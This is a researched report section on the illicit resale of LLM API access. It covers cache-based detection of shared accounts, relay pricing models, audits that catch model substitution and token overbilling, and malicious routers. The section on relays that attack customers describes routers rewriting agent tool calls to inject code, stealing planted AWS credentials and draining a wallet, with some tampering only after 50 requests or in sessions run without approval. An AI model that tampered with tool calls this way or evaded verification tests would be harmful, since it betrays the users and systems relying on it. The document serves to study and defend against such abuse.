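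Prompt caches offer a way to look for this sharing. Sun and colleagues used them to test whether two customers of one relay were reaching the provider through the same account. They controlled both customers, here called A and B, and sent four requests:

1. A sent a long random text.
2. B sent the same text.
3. A sent it again.
4. B sent a different random text.

A's repeat confirmed that the provider had stored the text. If the provider reported that B's first request reused it, B must have reached the same cache as A, since nobody else had sent that text. B's second text should show no reuse, which checks that the provider doesn't report reuse for everything.

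Sun and colleagues first set up all five gateways so that both customers shared one provider account. Every gateway showed reuse between the customers, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When they then gave the customers separate accounts on two of the gateways, including new-api, the reuse stopped.

They also tested relays run by other people. Three of the four whose software they could identify showed sharing, as did two more running unknown software. On two of the relays, sharing appeared in only 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid tests, as expected if a relay spread its customers over several accounts and two customers only occasionally landed on the same one. The samples are too small to estimate the size of either pool, and stored text can also expire between requests.

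Sharing an account does not show that a relay is illicit. On one route of OpenRouter, a lawful aggregator, there was reuse between customers in five out of five tests when OpenRouter supplied the provider account, and in none of five when each customer supplied their own key. Sun and colleagues found sharing on at least one route for 12 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter.

Some cache sharing between customers is hard for a relay to avoid. OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each customer organisation, and customers cannot simply buy more organisations. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a division within a customer's account, and allows 100 per organisation. An illicit relay with hundreds of fraudulent accounts has more caches, but its own customers will still share them if its software routes requests without regard to who sent them.

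This mixing can expose customers to one another. Someone who already has a copy of a confidential document could check whether another customer of the relay had recently sent it. On one live relay, Sun and colleagues recovered a sequence of eight words that they had planted themselves. The experiment took 258 requests, with each word known to be one of four possibilities. With 2,048 possibilities for each word, it would have taken more than 98,000 requests, so reading a stranger's prompts this way would be far harder.

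*KeyPooling* measures sharing among the customers of one relay, so it cannot show how many relays depend on the same supplier. Prompt cache reuse can also link different relays. If a researcher sends a text through one relay, repeats it through another and sees reuse, both requests probably reached the same provider account. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) use prompt caches to study this problem in *Uncovering and understanding hidden dependencies in the LLM API reseller ecosystem*. Hou and colleagues describe their tool, CacheTracer, as a way to infer hidden dependencies among resellers.

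Two relays may be connected in this way because one buys from the other, both buy from a third, or a thief sold the same key to both. They could also appear connected because both send requests through OpenRouter, and so reach the provider through OpenRouter's accounts. Counting OpenRouter as a shared illicit supplier would make the trade look more concentrated than it is.

Cache tests can also miss dependence between relays. Two relays may draw on the same large pool but use different accounts during the test. They may also buy different accounts from the same merchant. Their caches would then be separate and the relays would look independent, but both would lose their supplier if the merchant closed.

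Providers are better placed to find such a merchant. A provider could buy access from many relays, send a distinctive text through each and search its own logs for the accounts that sent it. It could then check whether those accounts were created with the same devices, cards or phone numbers. Shutting down the merchant would affect all the relays it supplied until they found another.

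## What resold access costs and why it is cheap

Some resellers charge yuan for each dollar of credit, some a percentage of the official token price, and others a flat monthly fee. The simplest common scale is US cents per dollar of face value, where face value is what the same use would cost at the provider's official prices. A price of 10 cents is a 90% discount. The conversions below use a rounded rate of seven yuan to the dollar.

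### Prices on one scale

Chinese relays usually charge 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for every $1 of tokens at face value, according to Qian. Some charge only 10 cents, or even 5.

Lenhard found a far cheaper offer in his mid-2026 survey, on one operator's price-comparison site: a package of $3,333 in official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is about 0.13 yuan, or under 2 US cents, per dollar of credit, a discount of about 98%. Lenhard describes the offer as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would mean paying nearly eight times the official price. He also gives the 0.13 in dollars instead of yuan. Reading it as the dollar price of $1 of credit gives a discount of 87%, close enough to the usual rate that the mistake is easy to miss.

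At the usual rate, the same package would have cost 3,333 yuan, so Lenhard's example is one very cheap offer and does not show that prices had fallen since Qian wrote. The relay also sets how fast a customer's credit runs down. If it deducts $2 of credit for $1 of use, the real price is twice the advertised one.

Poison Claude, the relay that ran on Amazon's free credit, advertised prices of 5 to 15 cents per dollar of face value, depending on the model. The largest discount that Google has mentioned is 97%. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese news report by 龙, takes that figure from a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. If the figure refers to token prices, buyers paid as little as 3 cents per dollar. If it refers to subscriptions, the top ChatGPT and Claude plans, which 龙 lists at $200 a month, would have cost $6.

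A discount on a subscription is worth more than the same discount on tokens, because a heavy user already gets more from a subscription than its price would buy through the API. Suppose a $200 plan allows $2,000 of use at API prices, and a reseller sells it for $40. The plan is discounted 80%, but a buyer who uses the full allowance pays only 2 cents per dollar of use at API prices. Okta reports discounts of 70–90% off subscription prices. Kirk gives the same range but also works for Okta, so the two reports count as one finding.

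Some sellers rent out a share of an account. eSentire's *hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes an advertisement for ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's $20-a-month plan, on an account shared with its original owner, at $6.99 for one month or $34.99 for a year. The seller promised free replacements only during the first month, and the annual price was a better deal than paying monthly only if the account lasted more than five months. The annual price may have been low because the account was unlikely to last that long.

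Flat fees are harder to convert to a price per dollar of face value because the result depends on how much the customer uses. Jet Night, the relay that Google linked to nearly $1 million of charges on one victim's account, sold unlimited use for about $60 a month. A customer who used $420 of tokens a month would pay 14 cents per dollar of face value, and one who used $2,000 would pay 3 cents. David has seen many Reddit threads offering "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month. A customer on that plan would pay the usual relay price per dollar if they used $140 of tokens a month.

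| Offer | Advertised price | Cents per dollar of face value |
|---|---|---|
| Package in Lenhard's survey | 425 yuan for $3,333 of credit | 1.8 |
| Largest discount from Google | Up to 97% off | 3, if the discount is on tokens |
| Poison Claude | 5–15% of official token prices | 5–15 |
| Usual Chinese relay, from Qian | 1 yuan per $1 of tokens | 14 |
| Jet Night | About $60 a month, unlimited | 14 at $420 of use a month, 3 at $2,000 |
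| Subscriptions, from Okta | 70–90% off | Depends on how much use the plan allows |

These are prices from the cheap end of the market. As Wu and colleagues found, some relays charge the official price or more.

### Where the discount comes from

Chinese developers explain the low prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals". According to Qian, it means a relay can profit from cheap accounts, from giving customers less than they paid for, and from records of what customers send.

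The best-supported explanation for the low prices is cheap accounts. Investigators have traced stolen keys to relays, and Poison Claude advertised that it used free credit. Its operators had a reason to make their supply sound harmless, so they may have used stolen accounts too, but Amazon's free credit offer was large enough to support their prices.

Split subscriptions are another plausible source of cheap access. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Claude's $20 plans had let heavy users run expensive models at a flat price, often through OpenClaw, an open-source tool for AI agents that can work around the clock. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover such outside tools and began charging their users by usage. The gap between flat fees and API prices was therefore large enough for Anthropic to change its terms, but the change does not show how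 much of the heavy use came from resellers.

Some operators also avoid paying for the access they use. Lenhard describes abusers who dispute their own card payments after using the service, and others who fund accounts with prepaid cards. A provider that bills after use may be unable to collect more than the card holds. His forum sources are good evidence that operators discuss these methods, but not of how much access the methods supply.

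The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher lists much the same sources but gives no evidence of its own. It also points out that a relay can be only as reliable as its source of accounts, so a very low price may also mean frequent interruptions.

A relay can also sell below cost to attract customers. According to a post on the investor site Futunn, Justin Sun, founder of the TRON cryptocurrency network, launched a relay platform called B.AI and announced daily subsidies of at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and 10 billion tokens. This is a promoter's announcement, and it does not show whether the providers had approved the service. If a relay does subsidise its customers, its price is a poor guide to what its accounts cost.

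An operator can lower its costs without changing the advertised price by giving customers less than they paid for. In model substitution, the relay answers with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues found much worse answers from some relays than from the official API, which is good evidence that the practice exists. A relay can also charge for more tokens than the customer used. Qian notes that this is hard to detect from the outside, because a relay that switches between accounts loses the prompt cache, which also raises token charges.

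The sale of customers' logs is the least certain source. A relay can store every prompt and answer. Logs from a programming assistant also contain long chains of reasoning and code that a person has checked, which would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers say relays use cheap access mainly to attract customers and earn their real profit from the logs. Qian thinks prices of 5 or 10 cents depend on selling logs.

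Nobody has verified that relays collect and sell logs systematically. Qian points to datasets of Claude Opus 4.6 answers, of unclear origin, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A relay could have supplied them, but so could anyone with a Claude account. Okta also lists selling prompts as an incentive for relays, but it cites Qian, so it adds no independent evidence.

### What a seller has to charge

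A simple model shows how these sources affect the price. For each credential, let:

- p be the price the seller charges per dollar of face value
- V be the face value customers use before the credential reaches its limit or stops working
- f be the share of customers' payments lost to fees, disputes or frozen funds
- A be the cost of getting the credential
- R be the cost of refunds and replacements

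The seller's profit on the credential is then:

profit = p × V × (1 − f) − A − R

In an invented example, an account holds $100 of credit and costs the seller $6. Refunds and replacements cost another $2 on average, and the seller loses 5% of payments. At 14 cents per dollar of face value, customers pay $14 for the whole credit and the seller receives $13.30. After $8 of costs, the profit is $5.30.

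The lowest price that covers the costs, or floor price, is the one at which profit is zero:

floor price = (A + R) ÷ (V × (1 − f))

With the same numbers, the floor price is $8 divided by $95, or 8.4 cents. If the provider shuts the account after customers use $50, it doubles to 16.8 cents. Doubling the payment losses to 10% raises the floor price only to 8.9 cents, because the seller still keeps most of each payment.

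R depends on what the seller sells. A relay that loses an account gets less use out of it, so the loss appears in V. Someone who sells whole accounts may have to replace a lost one. 龙 reports that some sellers promise free new credentials if the provider bans the first. If a replacement costs $6 and one buyer in three needs one, R is $2.

The model also gives a rough limit on what Poison Claude paid for accounts. Resold at 5 to 15 cents per dollar, a $100 credit would bring in $5 to $15, so the operators would lose money if an account and its refunds cost more than that. Accounts that also earned Amazon's second $100 could cost twice as much. Anthropic's free credit for new API accounts, which Qian puts at $5, would sell for 70 cents at the usual relay price, so it is worth collecting only for someone who can open accounts for less.

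For a split subscription, A is the price of the plan. An operator who pays $200 for the plan, loses 5% of payments and charges 14 cents per dollar of use at face value must sell about $1,500 of that use to break even. The operator loses money if the plan's limits don't allow that much use, or if too few people share the plan.

Stolen keys have by far the lowest floor price. If a thief has the same $8 of costs and gets a key that can supply $100,000 of use, the floor is less than a hundredth of a cent per dollar of face value. Even if the key cost $500, the floor would be about half a cent. Google saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, so a key of this size is realistic. Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the older practice of using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

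Sellers with stolen keys have no reason to charge their floor price while other relays charge 14 cents, because they only need to be cheap enough to attract customers. If stolen keys cannot meet all the demand, the remaining buyers must use farmed credit or subscriptions, which cost more to supply and so keep the market price up. At 8.4 cents, the seller of the $100,000 key would receive about $8,000 after payment losses, nearly all of it profit.

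But the thief has to sell that use quickly, because the owner may revoke the key within hours or days. If Poison Claude's 872 active users each consumed $50 a month, the relay would need more than two months to use up $100,000. A thief with a large key therefore needs to reach many buyers and may accept a very low price from a big relay. This could also explain Jet Night's unlimited plan, since another request costs the relay almost nothing while the key works, and any capacity left when the key stops working is worthless.

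Log sales would lower the floor price further. If an operator earns L from the logs of one credential, the floor becomes (A + R − L) ÷ (V × (1 − f)). To lower the $100 account's floor from 8.4 cents to 5, the operator would need to earn $3.25 from that account's logs. At 5 cents, a laboratory could instead spend that $3.25 on $65 worth of answers to questions it chose. Log sales on this scale would therefore make sense only if the logs were at least as useful to the laboratory as those answers, or if the operator could sell them to several buyers.

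Prices of 5 cents do not prove that relays sell logs, because free credit or stolen keys could also explain them. Substituting models also conflicts with selling logs. A laboratory that pays for Claude's answers would not want those of a cheaper model, so an operator who does both has to deceive the log buyer as well as the customer.

### What advertised prices leave out

Some offers are fraudulent. One seller offered an account on an AI video service for $40 in cryptocurrency, claiming that an account created for the purpose would last longer than a hacked one. According to Okta, the seller supplied a login and promised that it would become a paid membership after the free trial. The promise was false, and the seller had already cheated other customers and been banned from BreachForums, a criminal forum. The $40 was only the seller's asking price and doesn't show what such an account was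 worth.

Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research raised a broader objection to advertised prices in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), a study of public chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and passwords. They asked why anyone would sell valuable credentials for a tiny fraction of their worth. They concluded that the channels were full of cheats, that the goods were hard to turn into money, and that more capable criminals avoided the cheats by working in trusted groups. They also thought that estimates of the trade's size were enormously exaggerated because they treated advertised goods as real wealth.

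This evidence comes from another market, and only part of the argument applies to AI access. A low price is less suspicious for AI access than for a bank login. Someone with a working login to an account containing $10,000 could try to take the money, but a thief with a key good for $100,000 of AI usage usually has no use for that much, so selling it cheaply is one of the few ways to profit. A relay's customers also find out quickly if their requests go unanswered, although they may not notice if the relay substitutes a cheaper model.

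A reseller can earn far less than the bill its customers run up, so bills are an unreliable guide to the size of the trade. Use billed at $1 million would sell for $140,000 at 14 cents per dollar of face value, and for $30,000 at 3 cents. If the customers were on a flat plan, the reseller's income would depend on the number of subscribers instead.

Website traffic is also a poor measure of sales. Lenhard found that the ten busiest relays he tracked had a combined 3.6 million visits a month. That is good evidence of public interest, but visitors may be comparing prices or checking their balances. One relay directory runs a daily lottery for API keys, which attracts people who pay nothing.

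Even a real sale may not give the buyer the advertised discount. Suppose a programming session would cost $10 without a prompt cache, and $8 of that is for repeated text. If Anthropic charged 90% less for the repeated text, a direct customer would pay $2.80. A relay that lost the cache and charged 14 cents per dollar of face value would charge $1.40. The customer would save 50%, not the advertised 86%. If the relay also counted twice as many tokens as the customer used, the customer would save nothing.

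### How to tell whether the market has shrunk

A higher price alone does not show that an intervention has worked, because prices also rise when more people want to buy, for example after a provider releases a better model. Sales volume helps to distinguish the two causes.

| Price | Volume | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Access is scarcer or costs sellers more |
| Lower | Lower | Fewer people want to buy |
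| Higher | Higher | More people want to buy |
| Lower | Higher | Sellers have found cheaper or larger supplies |

Suppose relays sell access with a face value of $10 million a month at 14 cents per dollar. After an intervention, they sell $6 million a month at 20 cents, probably because supply has become scarcer. Use has fallen by 40%, but sellers' revenue has fallen by only 14%, from $1.4 million to $1.2 million. If use had fallen only to $8 million at 20 cents, their revenue would have risen to $1.6 million. An intervention can therefore reduce the use of resold access while making the business more attractive to the sellers who remain.

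A large shutdown may also reduce supply and demand together, by removing accounts and scaring off buyers. Sales could then collapse with almost no change in price, so the shutdown would look like a failure if judged by price alone.

Changes in official prices can also distort comparisons over time. If Anthropic halved its token prices and relays still charged 1 yuan per dollar of credit, buyers would pay half as much per token, but the price on the common scale would stay at 14 cents. Volume measured at face value would halve even if customers used as many tokens as before. Such comparisons therefore need token counts as well as face value.

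A relay can also raise its real price without changing its price list, by substituting models more often or overcounting tokens. Researchers could detect this by regularly buying the same model from the same relays, giving it the same tasks, and checking the quality of the answers and the amount charged. They would also need to record which relays had closed, because the average price among the surviving relays could look stable while much of the market disappeared.

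Volume is harder to measure. A provider can count only the tokens used by accounts it has linked to relays, so a fall in that count could mean that resale has declined or that the accounts have become harder to identify. A count of public websites can also fall because sellers have moved to private groups. Lenhard's monthly visits to the 49 relays he tracks could begin a useful price series, but they cannot show how much each relay sells.

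## How buyers judge sellers whose goods they cannot check

Someone who pays for resold access to Claude can't tell much about the service from the answers it returns. A cheaper model may have written them, the account behind them may close tomorrow, and the operator may keep a copy of everything the customer sent. The seller knows far more about these things than the buyer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, uses second-hand cars as its example of such a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

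Dishonest sellers could drive honest ones out of the resale market for model access in the same way. In an invented example, an honest relay spends 8 cents to supply $1 of Claude use at face value, while a dishonest one spends 2 cents to supply a cheaper model instead. Buyers would pay 14 cents for Claude and 3 cents for the substitute. If 60% of relays are honest, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay up to 9.6 cents. At that price the honest relay earns 1.6 cents and the dishonest one 7.6, so dishonest relays have more money to grow. Once the honest share drops to 40%, buyers will pay only 7.4 cents, which is less than honest relays spend, so they must close or start cheating.

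The trade has not collapsed like this, partly because some of its defects show up quickly. Customers notice at once when an account stops working and can switch sellers. With some effort, they can also test which model answered. They can't test whether the operator reads or stores their prompts, which matters because some operators may sell the logs.

### Which model answered

Zhang and colleagues closely tested three of their 17 shadow APIs, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and offered a wide range of models. They bought access to the same eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each, which gave them 24 combinations of API and model. They then used LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a library of known models' answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised.

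That is not a 46% rate of cheating. Only six of the 11 matched an obviously weaker model or mode:

- GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at two relays.
- GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, at one.
- DeepSeek-Chat matched Google's small Gemma model at one.
- DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek's non-reasoning model at two.

Of the other five, two matched a larger and more expensive model from the same family, two matched a newer version of Gemini, and one matched another version of the DeepSeek model being sold. A relay has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered, so some of these mismatches may be test errors.

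The two GPT-5 matches are also doubtful. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, those two relays scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%. LLMmap can identify only models in its library, so the relays may have used a stronger model outside it. A separate statistical test found that their answers differed from the official GPT-5's. Customers were probably not getting the official service, but the evidence does not show what they were getting.

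Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was running. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 cases would produce less than one false alarm on average. The error rate could be higher in the real market, because the researchers tried only three kinds of substitution, all with models that LLMmap already recognised.

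The largest drop came on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three relays. On a legal test, the relays scored at least 40 percentage points lower than Google's API. But the relays' Gemini 2.5 Flash had passed the fingerprint test, so these drops are not evidence that the relays swapped in a different model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays used the real model but reduced or switched off the reasoning it does before answering, to save money.

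The three relays also did almost equally badly, each giving the same answers as Google's API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. Three operators who cut costs independently would be unlikely to get such similar results. They may have shared a supplier, or the relay software may have dropped the same setting from every request.

A buyer could easily miss it if a seller substituted Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for GPT-4o-mini. Their scores differed clearly only on the mathematics competition, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%. Someone who mostly asks for summaries or translations might never notice the substitution.

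The researchers ran the tests between September and December 2025 and do not extend the results to the other 14 relays. The market and the models have changed a lot since then.

### Newer tests and repeat visits

The most recent audit, from November 2026, covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, Wu and colleagues picked 25 questions that the official version usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong. They sent each question five times to each of 20 relays and compared the answers with fresh ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. All 20 relays had English websites, accepted cards or PayPal, and let customers start with $15 or less, so they were not a random sample, and the study leaves out most of the Chinese market.

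Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, which is suggestive but misses the 5% threshold researchers usually require. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and quality across 24 cases. They said this refuted the idea that expensive relays are more faithful, but the cases came from only three relays, which is too few to refute it. A buyer could reasonably treat a low price as a mild warning without assuming that a high price guarantees faithful answers.

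The worst relay answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, against 100% for Anthropic. Even a gap that big has several possible causes. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, the official Claude model got 20 of 40 questions right, but only 6 when it was told to decline questions it could not answer. A relay that adds hidden instructions to each request could therefore make the genuine model look like a cheaper one.

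Passing the test is also weak evidence of honesty. Wu and colleagues simulated dishonest relays by mixing official answers with those of cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the Opus answers, the test caught every simulated relay. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, supplied a quarter of the Astra answers, the test caught only 4% of the relays, and when Luna supplied half, it caught 78%. These rates probably overstate how well the test works, because the researchers chose the questions partly by checking which ones the same cheaper models failed.

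Relays can also change from week to week. Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine differed from the official service both times, 19 differed neither time, five stopped differing and two started. Small changes around the cut-off probably explain several of the seven switches, but one looked like more than noise. A relay that charged the official price matched Astra in the first round, so a customer who tested it then, before paying, would have found nothing wrong. In the second round it fell 25 percentage points behind. Some of its answers said the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, while others to the same question were correct, so part of its traffic had probably gone to an older model.

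In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found similar variation among ten commercial gateways. They trained a program to recognise the answers of 24 models, then measured how often each gateway's answers resembled those of the advertised model. The program recognised 97% of GPT-5 answers obtained through OpenAI. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five scored at least 89%, and the others scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

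They also tested memory by telling the model a preference, changing it during a 25-message conversation, and asking for it at the end. The official GPT-4o answered correctly in all five attempts, but one gateway's version did so in only two. The gateway may have swapped the model or cut the start of the conversation to save tokens. The official GPT-4o-mini often failed too, so a failure by a cheap model is weak evidence against the seller.

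Lin and colleagues do not show that any of the ten gateways lacked the providers' approval, and they measured each service during one period from one place. Their study is therefore evidence about how much a middleman can change without telling the customer, but not about how often illicit relays do so.

### What the bill counts

Most of the ten gateways charged what their price lists and reported token counts implied. Two charged more, by 7.6% and 62.8%. This check cannot detect a false token count, because the gateway reports the count. One gateway that passed reported about 365,000 output tokens for the GPT-4o tests, while OpenAI reported about 201,000. The gateway's answers may have been longer, since a different model or setting can produce more text, but a customer could not tell from the invoice.

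Wu and colleagues found clearer discrepancies by sending identical requests to relays and to the official APIs. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Three relays counted about 4,400 tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36. The extra tokens were mostly a fixed block that the relay marked as cached, as would happen if it added the same long instructions to every request, though a false count could look the same.

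At six relays, the researchers could read their balance before and after the tests. The charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, and at one relay they included thousands of tokens per request that the researchers had not written. At that relay's prices, the extra input cost less than a tenth of a cent on a short question. A hobbyist would hardly notice it, but a company that sent a million such requests would pay almost $900 extra.

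### Relays that attack their customers

The model behind a programming assistant can send a tool call, an instruction that makes the customer's own program run a command or install software. A relay sits between the model and the program, so it can rewrite the instruction.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers, their name for services that pass requests to models, for malicious behavior. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods) and Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen touched Amazon Web Services credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet.

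The rates were 3.6% for paid routers and 2% for free ones, but the paid rate comes from a single case, which is too little to show that paying is more dangerous. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that all 17 routers that touched the planted credentials were free. Someone who gives model access away has to cover the cost somehow, and stealing from users is one way.

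A trial period would not have exposed the most careful attackers. One router began tampering only after the first 50 requests. Another tampered only with sessions in which the customer's program ran commands without asking for approval.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 responses from 20 relays. This is consistent with one paid relay in 28 being malicious, because a sample of 20 would then contain none about half the time. Their requests were also single questions, which would not trigger an attack that waits for a long session. Four relays did return tool calls after the request had switched tools off, but the calls were for a dummy tool and none appeared in the second round.

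Customers see only the first router in a chain, Help Net Security notes, so the attacker may be someone other than the seller. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the risk by setting up badly protected relays as decoys. Other people soon added these to working routes, and about 2 billion tokens of strangers' traffic passed through them. Liu and colleagues counted 99 exposed credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which was running commands without a person's approval in 401 of them. An honest reseller who buys cheap capacity from someone else could unknowingly send customers' code through such a relay.

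### Ratings, guarantees and rankings

Criminal markets have dealt with unreliable sellers for decades. Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *How to Disrupt a Market*, describe cybercrime forums as illicit versions of eBay, where sellers hide behind nicknames, doctor screenshots, and sell "exclusive" card data to several customers. To help buyers judge sellers, the forums provide ratings, comments and records of past deals. Only some of these methods have been documented in the trade in AI access.

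| Method | What it helps a buyer judge | Where it is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ratings | Whether earlier buyers got what they expected | Other illicit markets |
| Vouching | Whether established members know the seller | Other illicit markets |
| Escrow | Whether the goods arrive before the seller is paid | Other illicit markets |
| Bans | Whether a forum has caught the seller cheating | Both, but for AI access only one case |
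| Replacement guarantees | Whether the seller expects accounts to last | AI access |
| Uptime and price rankings | Whether a relay is working, and what it charges | AI access |
| Model tests and badges | Whether answers resemble those of the advertised model | AI access |

Customer ratings may well exist for AI access too, since some traders sell it on Taobao, but none of the audits examined them. Ratings would be good evidence that a key worked when it arrived, but would reveal little about which model answered, because customers could not tell.

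Vouching means that an existing member stakes their own reputation on a newcomer. Darkode, a criminal forum that police shut down in 2015, admitted people this way. Vouching suits small groups that trade valuable goods. A relay seeking hundreds of customers and selling access at 14 cents per dollar of face value can't rely on personal introductions, and its customers have less to lose.

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Silk Road, an online drug market, used escrow. It suits a single delivery better than a service that someone uses every day for months. A relay's customers can get much of the same protection by prepaying only a small amount, such as $15, because that is the most they can lose if the relay disappears.

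A ban protects buyers only if they hear about it. In Okta's example, the seller of the fake AI video membership found a buyer despite a ban from BreachForums. The ban covered only that forum, so the seller could carry on elsewhere, and could also have started again under another name. A reputation is worth protecting only if it took time to build and the seller would lose it by cheating. For the same reason, closing a forum can hurt its honest sellers more than its frauds.

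Replacement guarantees solve part of the problem because they cost bad sellers more. Suppose a replacement costs the seller $6 and carries the same guarantee as the original account. If one account in ten fails during the guarantee period, the seller pays about 67 cents per sale for replacements. If half of them fail, the seller pays $6. A seller with poor accounts therefore cannot match the offer at the same price unless they don't intend to honour it. Customers have reason to worry about this because individual relays tend to be short-lived. A guarantee also covers only failures the customer can see, so it doesn't protect against model substitution or stored prompts.

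Rankings have the same weakness. A relay whose accounts have all stopped working can stay online by sending requests to a cheaper model, the practice buyers fear. In a ranking by uptime, it would then place above an honest competitor that reports an outage.

Some sites test relays directly for model substitution. Zhang and colleagues saw several of these sites appear, and saw relays use badges on their price pages to claim that they had passed model verification. Nobody has shown that the badges are reliable. Wu and colleagues read the public descriptions of two testing sites and found no data on how often the tests flag honest relays or pass dishonest ones. They also found that some lists of recommended relays included paid placements. Relays could also cheat if they learned to recognise the test questions, and researchers have already trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

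Buyers could run the tests themselves, but the best tests compare a relay with the provider's own API. The people who depend most on relays are the least able to do this. For example, a developer in Shanghai who uses a relay because Anthropic does not serve China has no official answers to compare with the relay's.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers offer a simple way to verify which model produced an answer, mainly so that researchers can trust their results. Customers could use the same service to identify honest relays, which would solve the problem Akerlof described, but in a trade that providers want to close. OpenAI would have to weigh the benefit to researchers and deceived customers against the extra business for resellers who really do supply its models.

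### An experiment in making a market worse

Police or companies could also try to shrink an illicit market by making buyers distrust sellers. They could post false reviews that make good sellers look bad, or interfere with goods so that buyers blame the seller. Gallo and colleagues tested both ideas in an online game in 2022 and published the results in July 2026.

They analysed 392 participants in 56 groups of seven. Each group had three sellers and four buyers, who kept their roles for 20 rounds. In each round:

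1. Each seller chose to make up to two goods, of regular or high quality, then set a price and wrote an advertisement. The advertisement could be false.
2. Buyers took turns in a random order. Each saw the price, the advertised quality, the seller's identifier, the last three ratings and the average rating, and could buy one item.
3. The buyer learned the true quality and rated the seller from 1 to 5.

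A high-quality good cost the seller 50 points to make and was worth 150 to the buyer, while a regular one cost 10 and was worth 30. A seller's second unit cost twice as much as the first. If every buyer received a high-quality good at the lowest possible cost, the group would gain 350 points per round. Gallo and colleagues defined market efficiency as the share of those 350 points that the group earned.

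Fourteen groups played this basic version. In another 14 groups, each rating had a 20% chance of being replaced by a different one, chosen at random. In 14 more, each purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and the buyer was not told why. The last 14 groups faced both problems. The main results cover the final ten rounds, after participants had learned how the market worked.

| Final ten rounds | No interference | False ratings | Failed deliveries | Both |
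|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 29% | 35% | 9% | 7% |
| Points per seller per round | 50 | 38 | 18 | 21 |
| Goods sold per round | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Buyers who chose not to buy | 25% | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| Largest seller's share of sales | 41% | 47% | 59% | 56% |

Failed deliveries cut market efficiency by 70% and sellers' earnings by 63%. Part of the loss was automatic, because goods that never arrive benefit nobody. After allowing for that, efficiency was still 55% lower because buyers stopped trusting the sellers and bought less.

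The false ratings had no statistically significant effect on efficiency. Gallo and colleagues think this is because buyers tended to return to the seller they had used in the previous round. In the basic game, they returned 53% of the time when that seller had something available, and a buyer with a reliable supplier has little need for public ratings. But false ratings might still work in some cases. With only 14 groups in each version, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in efficiency of about 30% to a large rise. The false ratings were also random errors, which are a mild form of attack because they sometimes improve a bad seller's score. The researchers suggest testing false low ratings aimed only at the best sellers.

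Failed deliveries also helped the largest seller, whose share of sales rose from 41% to 59%. A seller with one sale in a round had a 20% chance that every delivery would fail, compared with only 4% for a seller with two sales, because both deliveries had to fail. Sellers who lost all their deliveries struggled to sell in the next round, while those who lost one of two did not. Small sellers therefore lost their reputations faster, and their customers moved to the largest seller.

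### How far the game applies to AI access

The number of goods sold fell by only 18%, so the 70% figure does not mean that the market shrank by 70%. One in five of the goods sold then disappeared, so buyers received about a third fewer than in the basic game, assuming that sellers otherwise delivered equally often. That reduction is the more relevant figure for a provider that wants less unauthorised use of its models, and it is still large for an intervention that did not affect four out of five deliveries.

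The basic market also achieved only 29% of its possible gains before any intervention. Buyers lost about 12 points a round on average, so the sellers were already taking advantage of them. Buyers in the real trade would probably leave a market where they lost money every week. Those who remain presumably get something worth paying for, and may be harder to drive away.

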